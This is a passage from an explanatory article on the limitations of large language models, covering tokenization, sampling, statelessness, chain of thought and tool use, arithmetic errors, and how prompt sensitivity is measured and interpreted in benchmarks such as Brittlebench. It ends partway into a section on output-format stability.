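# Limitations of large language models: prompt sensitivity, planning, memory and interpretability

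## How a language model answers, and what counts as a limitation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do many programs that write software, search documents or solve mathematical problems. The text that a user or another program supplies is called the prompt, and the model's continuation is the answer.

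Researchers and critics commonly attribute four limitations to large language models. The first is prompt sensitivity, meaning that a model's output can change when someone rewords the prompt without changing the task. The second is weak planning, meaning that models choose and order steps poorly when a goal takes many steps to reach. The third is limited memory. Critics say that after training, models retain no new information beyond the text in their current input. The fourth is opacity, since nobody can fully explain how a model's internal computation produces a particular output. How accurate each of these claims is depends on how a model gets from a question to an answer.

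### From a question to the next token

Suppose the prompt is "What is 378 × 64?" The software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the usual way of choosing tokens starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges it into one symbol. This is repeated until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, typically 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A common word such as "the" becomes one token, while "cryptocurrency" may split into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". Models split numbers differently. Among those that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares, Meta's Llama 3 has a single token for "147", while Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into individual digits.

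The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of a few thousand numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, so the list for "64" comes to carry information about the multiplication sign and the "378" as well. The final layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from the input text to the probabilities for the next token.

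A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets them, at first by adjusting them over an enormous quantity of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the lookup table alone accounts for about 525 million, with a list of 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. Ordinary use of the model does not change the weights.

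A list of probabilities is not yet an answer. As a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning points out, the network's output is a probability for every token, and a separate step, sampling, picks one with some randomness. If token *i* has the score s_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. A developer can also do without chance and always take the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

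The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the result. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Even an answer of just "24192" takes several passes, because the usual vocabularies have no token for a five-digit number. The model also has to produce the leading digits first, whereas people multiplying on paper start from the right and carry to the left. Each pass builds on the tokens already in the text, even if they are wrong.

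The correct product is 24192, but a model with greedy decoding answered 24072 in an experiment in *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject. The model also gave 299 × 89 as 26911 instead of 26611, though it got 952 × 76 right. In both wrong answers, the outer digits are correct and the error is in the middle.

### What a model has to go on

The same experiment then added a set of elementary skills before each question, such as multiplying two single digits, along with an example that used them to build up a product step by step. The model now solved all three problems. Its weights were identical in both runs, so the whole difference came from the context, the text the model had been given when it answered.

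A bare model can draw only on its weights and its context. When a program calls a model twice, the weights are the same both times, and nothing from the first call reaches the second unless the program sends it again. If a user gives a name in one request and asks for it in the next, the model can supply it only if the second request contains the first. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its interface for developers as stateless, so the developer sends the full history of a conversation with every message. The developer may write the earlier replies in that history instead of using ones Claude produced. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise tells developers that each text generation request is independent of the others.

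OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. In Anthropic's trial version, a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. This storage is outside the model and doesn't change its weights. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input with each request, according to *conversation state*, a page of its developer documentation. Chatbots that appear to remember a user for months commonly rely on external memory, which means that a program puts text from saved notes or files back into the context.

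The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any written reasoning towards this limit. Longer contexts take more computation to process.

### Written reasoning and tools

A person who cannot multiply 378 by 64 mentally will write down 1512 for 378 × 4 and 22680 for 378 × 60, and then add the two. Models can do much the same. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) expresses the idea in terms of probability. Where a model would otherwise go straight from a question x to an answer y, it first generates the steps z, and the two together have the probability

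P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The second factor explains the benefit. When the model reaches the answer, the partial results are already in the context, so later forward passes can use them without recomputing them. The same factor also explains a risk, because wrong partial results are just as available to those passes as correct ones.

At first, users had to ask for such steps. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Roitman dates these models to 2024 and names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the early examples.

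An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. The model only generates text, and a surrounding program runs the tools. In one set of experiments in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), for instance, a model calls a calculator by writing the word "CALCULATOR:" and an arithmetic expression, and the program computes the value. The experiments take that value as the answer, whereas an agent's program would add it to the context and run the model again. The systems that now carry out long software tasks use this kind of loop, which can run for hours, with tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code.

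### Three questions to ask of a claimed limitation

Claims such as "Language models cannot do arithmetic", for years a stock example of a limitation, leave three questions open. Does the limitation apply only to the bare model, or also to a system with tools and notes? Is the model unable to do the task, or does it often succeed but not reliably? Does the limitation come from the architecture (the basic design of the network) or from how developers have trained present models?

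**Bare model or system.** Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models of that year, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They set 500 multiplications, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told the models to return only the result and use no tools. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 generated about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% of the products exactly right. With maximum reasoning, it generated about 8,700 tokens per problem and got 97.8% right. On addition and subtraction, its score rose from 76.6% to 98.4%. Other models gained less from more reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 20.6% to only 42.2% on multiplication. Because the researchers could not inspect the companies' servers to rule out the use of a calculator, they treat the commercial models' scores as upper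 bounds. Newer models have since replaced these, so the gap between two settings of the same model is now more useful than the individual scores.

A calculator closes most of the remaining gap. It does not err on a well-formed expression, however long the numbers, and such tools are now so widely used that they increasingly overshadow research into how well models calculate unaided, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). The model can still fail to recognise that it needs the calculator, or enter the wrong expression. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* used separate instructions for two families of models because a Gemma 3 model given the wording written for Qwen3 never called the calculator. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that ranged from trivial sums to products of trillion-scale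 numbers, and from well-known facts to invented ones. Without tools, six openly available models solved on average 15.5% of the hard tasks. With tools, the smaller of the two Llama models solved 79.5% of the single-step tasks across all levels of difficulty, but only 31.2% when the instructions told it to reason first about whether it needed a tool. Under those instructions, it described the call it was going to make but hardly ever made one. So even when a tool is infallible, the model and the tool have to be tested together. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, still describes deployed models as fallible at arithmetic despite their tools.

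**Inability or unreliability.** A score of 14.2% could mean that a model has roughly one chance in seven on every problem. It could equally mean that the model always solves one problem in seven and never solves the rest. Repeated attempts tell the two apart. If a model solves a given problem with probability A on one attempt, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is

A_K = 1 − (1 − A)^K

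If A is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is about 97%, but if A is zero, it stays at zero. Two models that both average 10% on the first attempt can therefore differ greatly in how many problems they solve at least once. A model with a 10% chance on every problem would be expected to solve about 97% of them within 32 attempts, while a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest would stay at 10%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of additions and multiplications, and found that models with similar first-attempt scores could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. Retrying can make up for a model's unreliability if someone or something can recognise the right answer, but it doesn't help with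 problems the model never solves.

Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, can make an unreliable ability look like a missing one. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learned multiplication from examples of which only a part, in some runs a tenth or a quarter, showed the steps of the schoolbook method. The rest gave only the result. Under greedy decoding, the model's accuracy was close to zero. With random sampling, its accuracy in some runs roughly matched the share of training examples that showed the steps. The model could multiply when it happened to start writing the steps. Reinforcement learning then made the steps its usual response. Its answers grew longer, and its accuracy under greedy decoding rose to 100%.

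**Architecture or training.** The errors in the middle of 24072 and 26911 have a plain arithmetical background. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and write a_i and b_j for them. The total in column k of the product is

t_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i · b_j + r_{k−1}

where r_{k−1} is the carry from the column before. The digit to write down is the remainder of t_k after division by 10, and the tens go into the next carry. For 378 × 64 the last digit needs only 8 × 4. The hundreds digit needs 7 × 6 and 3 × 4, plus a carry of 7 that itself depends on three other products of digits. The middle of a long product depends on nearly everything at once.

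A network can learn to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down any steps, but whether it does depends on how it is trained. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer network that learned from questions and answers alone and got less than 1% of the products right. It learned the digits at the two ends early on, but never learned most of those in the middle. A twelve-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on examples that included the written steps, and removed a few more steps in each round until only questions and answers were left. This network got 100% of the products right without writing any steps. It had the same architecture as the two-layer network that failed, so the failure came from the training. The result may not hold for the 15-digit numbers in the GPT-5 test. Every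 forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so beyond some length, multiplying two numbers must take more computation than one pass can do. But current models may fail on numbers much shorter than that.

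## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

A changed answer counts as prompt sensitivity only if the task has stayed the same. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "whats the capital of australia" are the same task, so a model that answers Canberra to the first and Sydney to the second is prompt-sensitive. Changing "Australia" to "Austria" removes only two letters but makes it a different task, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the answer should change.

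Researchers need a rule for deciding which edits leave the task unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test developed largely at Meta, counts an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) requires the old and new text to be true in the same circumstances. Neither rule considers how the text is split into tokens. An edited prompt may produce quite different tokens, but as Romanou and colleagues point out, this is irrelevant to a user who expects the same output.

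Developers also reword prompts to get different output. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of medical models, distinguishes this from unintended sensitivity, where the model's answer changes when it should stay the same.

### Hard cases

A typo normally leaves the task unchanged, so a changed answer is a fault unless the typo is in a word the logic depends on. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions that they had altered by adding typos, deleting small words, or splitting and merging words. It found only five in which the alteration had damaged something crucial, such as the phrase "greater than". But the rule that a changed answer is a fault sets no limit on how messy the text may be. By default, Romanou and colleagues' program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. Such a question may still have one correct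 answer, but a careful human reader would probably get it wrong more often too.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change the letter of the correct answer but usually not its content. If the correct option moves from B to D, the model's answer should change from B to D too. An option such as "both A and B" is an exception, because it refers to other options by letter and can become false in a new order.

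Replacing words with synonyms causes more trouble because it can make a question harder. One question in the test used by Kostić and colleagues asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "Hierarchy of needs". After a model had replaced words with synonyms, the answer became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The correct option is still D, so the edit passes the answer-key rule. But "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a student who had learned that name would now have to recognise a paraphrase of it. A wrong answer may be partly the tested model's fault and partly due to the harder question.

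Whether an added persona should change a model's answer depends on the question. The correct option in a multiple-choice question is the same whoever asks, so a changed choice is a fault. The answer to an open question can reasonably vary with the reader. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates reworded prompts for tests, can rewrite a text in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register. If a question about vaccines reads as though a child wrote it, a shorter and simpler answer is sensible because the wording gives new information about the reader, but the facts should stay the same.

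Adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt should not change a model's answer. If a problem about the price of apples mentions the shopkeeper's age, for example, the model should not use the age in its calculation. In medicine, deciding which details are relevant is often part of the task. A diagnosis may rightly change when the prompt mentions that the patient smokes, but not because of a stereotype that wouldn't mislead a doctor. Kostić and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which some models were highly sensitive to such stereotypes.

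An ambiguous question has no single correct answer, so two wordings may favour two reasonable readings. Incomplete instructions have a similar effect. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute a significant part of the sensitivity measured in text classification to prompts that leave the task underspecified. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four wordings of the instructions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses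 as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because all variants must match in task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring.

### Variation between runs of the same prompt

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so different answers to two wordings are weak evidence of prompt sensitivity by themselves. Above temperature zero, this variation is normal because the model's output is sampled. At temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, the output should be the same every time, but on real servers it often varies.

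For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The number of other people using the server at that moment can therefore affect which of two nearly equally likely tokens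 the model picks. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This approach is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

Rounding matters mainly when no next token is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible effects for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because a small difference early in a chain of thought can change everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that batch size and the number and version of the processors could all change the output under greedy decoding. According to Messing, the standard deviation of accuracy in those experiments reached nine percentage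 points.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of the correct one-word answer from 51% to 49%. The success rate falls by two points with sampling, but from 100% to zero with greedy decoding. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a related warning from the researcher Miller that a lower temperature may only shift the variance from differences between runs to differences between questions. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. GPT-5 has no such setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, notes that Anthropic removed the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7.

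A safer method is to run each wording several times and check whether the answers differ more between wordings than between runs. How much the runs differ depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but 34% of the variance in how many there were.

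A model can give the same answer every time it runs a prompt and still give a different one when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics from lung cancer samples and asked for the 20 genes, out of 127 borderline cases, that were most likely to be real findings. Each model ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero, and its lists for any one prompt were almost identical. But the lists for two wordings of the request had 17 genes in common for GPT-5.2, 3 for Gemini 3 and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

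These differences are not necessarily faults. The first wording called for using both the size of a gene's effect and the statistical evidence for it, while the second called for ranking mainly by size and using the evidence only to break ties. Riasat introduces the two prompts as equivalent but concedes that the criterion may differ between them. Under the answer-key rule they are different tasks, because a new criterion will generally produce a new list. Gemini 3 may therefore have been right to change its list and Claude Opus 4.5 wrong not to. On a request almost identical to the first wording, Claude's list had no genes in common with the reference list, which Riasat had ranked by statistical evidence alone.

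### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a model answers four questions, each worded in five ways, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Question C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Question D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
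| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The simplest measure is the spread, the difference between the scores for the best and worst wordings, here 75% − 50% = 25 points. The spread tends to grow as testers try more wordings, so it is hard to compare across studies that used different numbers of them. It also misses changes that cancel out. For example, wordings 1 and 3 both give 50%, although the model's results on questions B and C are reversed.

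Worst-case accuracy can be measured with the single wording that gives the lowest score on the whole test, which is 50% here, or with the worst wording for each question separately. The Second method gives 25%, because only question A is answered correctly under every wording. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark for this stricter measure. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarizes their finding that even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, and that these prompts were often impossible to predict.

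Agreement across paraphrases is the share of pairs of wordings that lead to the same result. Five wordings make ten pairs. All ten agree for questions A and D, six for B and four for C, which averages 75%. If testers compare the answers themselves, they need no answer key, so the measure also works for open questions. Its weakness is visible in question D, where the model is consistently wrong and still gets full marks for agreement. For lists, such as those in the gene study, a common choice is the Jaccard index,

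J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which divides the number of shared entries by the number of different entries in the two lists together. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes and contained 23 different ones, hence a value of 0.74.

A fourth measure concerns comparisons between models. Kendall's τ takes every pair of models and checks whether the two stand in the same order before and after the rewording. With n models and D reversed pairs,

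τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1))

if there are no ties. The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Kostić and colleagues treat two rankings as strictly equivalent if τ is above 0.9. For their 23 models, that allows at most 12 reversals among 253 pairs. With six models, a single reversal already brings τ down to 0.87. Rankings can also stay the same while every model gets worse, or change because two models were nearly level to begin with.

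### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

None of these measures compares the effect of wording with the effect of the questions themselves, some of which are simply harder. Romanou and colleagues do this by splitting the variance of the results in two, in a similar way to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j and 0 otherwise. Let m_i be the share of wordings in which it answers question i correctly, and m its overall accuracy. Each result's distance from the overall accuracy then has two parts:

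Y_ij − m = (m_i − m) + (Y_ij − m_i)

To get the variance, square both sides and average over all questions and wordings. The cross term drops out, because for each question the differences Y_ij − m_i add up to zero. Results that are only ever 0 or 1 have the variance m_i(1 − m_i) within a question, so that

Var(Y) = average of (m_i − m)² + average of m_i(1 − m_i)

The first term, the item part, is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second, the prompt part, is large when results on the same question change with the wording.

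In the example, m is 0.55 and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The item part is

(0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.55²) / 4 = 0.1475

and the prompt part is

(0 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.10

Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total variance, here 0.10 / 0.2475, or about 40%. To get one figure for a model across several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of its prompt parts by the sum of its total variances.

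The share can be high even when the problem is small. A model that answers every question correctly in 19 of 20 wordings has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is harder for it than any other. Its total variance is only 0.0475, and its accuracy is 95%.

The calculation assumes that a wording always leads to the same result. If runs vary, the variance has a third part. With D for the question, P for the wording and R for the run, the full formula is

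Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

where the last term is the variance between runs of the same prompt. Estimating it takes at least two runs per prompt, and Romanou and colleagues made only one. Question C shows the consequence. The model may always succeed in wordings 1 and 2 and always fail in the others, in which case the wording decides. It may equally have a 40% chance in every wording and have succeeded twice by luck. One run per wording cannot distinguish the two. In the second case, question C's contribution of 0.24 / 4 = 0.06 belongs to the runs, the true prompt part is 0.04 instead of 0.10, and brittleness falls from 40% to 16%. Since a single run adds any such luck to the prompt part, Romanou and colleagues call their figures upper bounds.

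Percentages from different studies may also be shares of different totals. Messing's 2.7% for MMLU is a share of the variance in the average score, where changes on individual questions largely cancel out. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt, but they use the variance of single answers as the total and apply much rougher edits.

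## How much small changes of wording matter

### Early results on examples and formatting

The largest recorded effects come from long-obsolete models. Around 2021, people usually gave a language model a task by writing a few solved examples into the prompt and then adding the new case. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that the prompt's format, the choice of examples and even their order could move the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 from near chance to near the best results of the time.

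In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) varied only the order of the examples in a prompt. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four short film reviews labelled positive or negative, and tried all 24 possible orders. With some orders a model classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly, and with others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model could work badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. On film reviews, order affected larger models less, but on some other tasks it still affected even models with billions of weights.

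The order of examples still matters, though less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. They ran ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy between orders averaged about 2 points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from changing the examples themselves. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5-nano's standard deviation between orders was 2.3 points, but some of that may be variation between runs.

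Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the formatting. Their program, FormatSpread, takes labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" and varies the capitals, separators, spacing and option numbering, but not the words. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program tries formats on small batches of questions, updates its estimate of each format's accuracy, and tests the promising ones more. It uses half of its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and the difference in accuracy between the two is the spread.

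Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, two versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, LLaMA 2 and Falcon had a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. The often-quoted gap of 76 points was the largest, and came from the LLaMA 2 with 13 billion weights. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion LLaMA 2 led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another.

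### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, covers newer models and many more kinds of change. It uses eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (general knowledge and science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K, with mathematical word problems, and HumanEval, with programming tasks. The edits fall into four groups:

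- Word-level noise: typos, missing small words, split or merged words, and stray spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Additions: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrase: a version by OpenAI's GPT-4o with different words, a different sentence structure, or both.

GPT-5 checked whether the altered questions kept their meaning. Three experts also judged a sample of the questions with the riskiest word-level edits, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. These checks tested whether the necessary information survived, but didn't measure how hard the noisy questions were to read.

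The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Word-level noise | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
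| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Inserting long runs of spaces affected Claude most, reducing its score by 6.5 points. Missing small words lowered it by 4.6 points and typos by 4.3, even at the heavy default setting. Extra spaces around punctuation, a much milder edit, lowered it by only 0.2.

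Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores of seven of the eight models. The exception was GPT-5, and its result is hard to interpret. Every edit except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even adding spaces around punctuation, so the new wording may not be the main reason its score fell after paraphrasing. The size of that fall also varied greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for it ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They had set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so the figures may not hold at higher reasoning settings.

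Padding mostly affected the open models. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%. Some of these losses probably reflect unreadable answers more than wrong ones, because Romanou and colleagues' program counts only answers inside a particular tag. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form.

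The most extreme losses were on programming tasks. Under word-level noise, Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% on HumanEval and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied errors from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", for example. A stray space that a person could ignore in an English sentence can stop a program from running. On GSM8K, the results depended on the model. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while additions raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%.

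A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption, because even one swap between neighbours counts as a change, and the two Llama models with 70 billion weights were less than two points apart to begin with. But quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the rankings considerably. The average rank correlation between the original and edited tests was about 0.65 for these edits, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation.

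Written reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust to small edits. Romanou and colleagues tested it with and without a chain of thought on prompts with typos, missing small words and inserted spaces. The edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without a chain of thought, and from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with one. GPT-5 also rated the quality of the reasoning lower after the edits. The accuracy comparison excluded questions for which an answer could not be extracted automatically from the output, so the losses are due to wrong answers, not unreadable ones.

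### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered the same questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the use of letters or numbers to label the options, and the form of answer requested.

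Hua and colleagues then marked the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without using the text it would write. In the alternative method, the model writes an answer and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the much harder GPQA.

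Stable rankings do not always require a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, an ordinary program that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. The judge also agreed closely with three human markers, so the steadier scores are probably not due to it accepting wrong answers.

The result casts doubt on some of the older figures. Sclar and colleagues also scored models by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. When Hua and colleagues tested a chat version of LLaMA 2, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. This doesn't prove that the 76-point gap was an artefact, because the tasks and the versions of the model were different. The spreads were even larger when Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer, but that method can also mark a correct answer wrong because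 of its form.

A model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt even when its overall accuracy stays about the same. For each benchmark, the human markers read one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 48% on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 14% of the sampled questions changed at least once, but Gemma 2's overall accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out. Such changes are tolerable when comparing models, but a user who asks a question in only one wording may get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

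*Flaw or Artifact?* and Brittlebench conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around clean questions, while Romanou and colleagues mostly damaged or added to the text. Their tests are most alike on clean paraphrases, where both find small effects on accuracy for most models. Hua and colleagues did not test typos, missing words or stray spaces, so their results are no reason to dismiss the losses from noise. Rigid marking may account for part of those losses, particularly for the small open models, but not for all of them, since Claude still lost 2.79 points when unreadable answers were excluded.

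### When the format is part of the task

Whether an unreadable answer counts as an artefact also depends on how the answer will be used. An examiner testing whether a model understands chemistry should accept a correct answer in any form, but a program that passes the model's output to another program often requires a particular format.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the two separately. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion weights to sort 4,000 news texts into four categories and return the result in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Each model ran the original instructions and each of three paraphrases three times.

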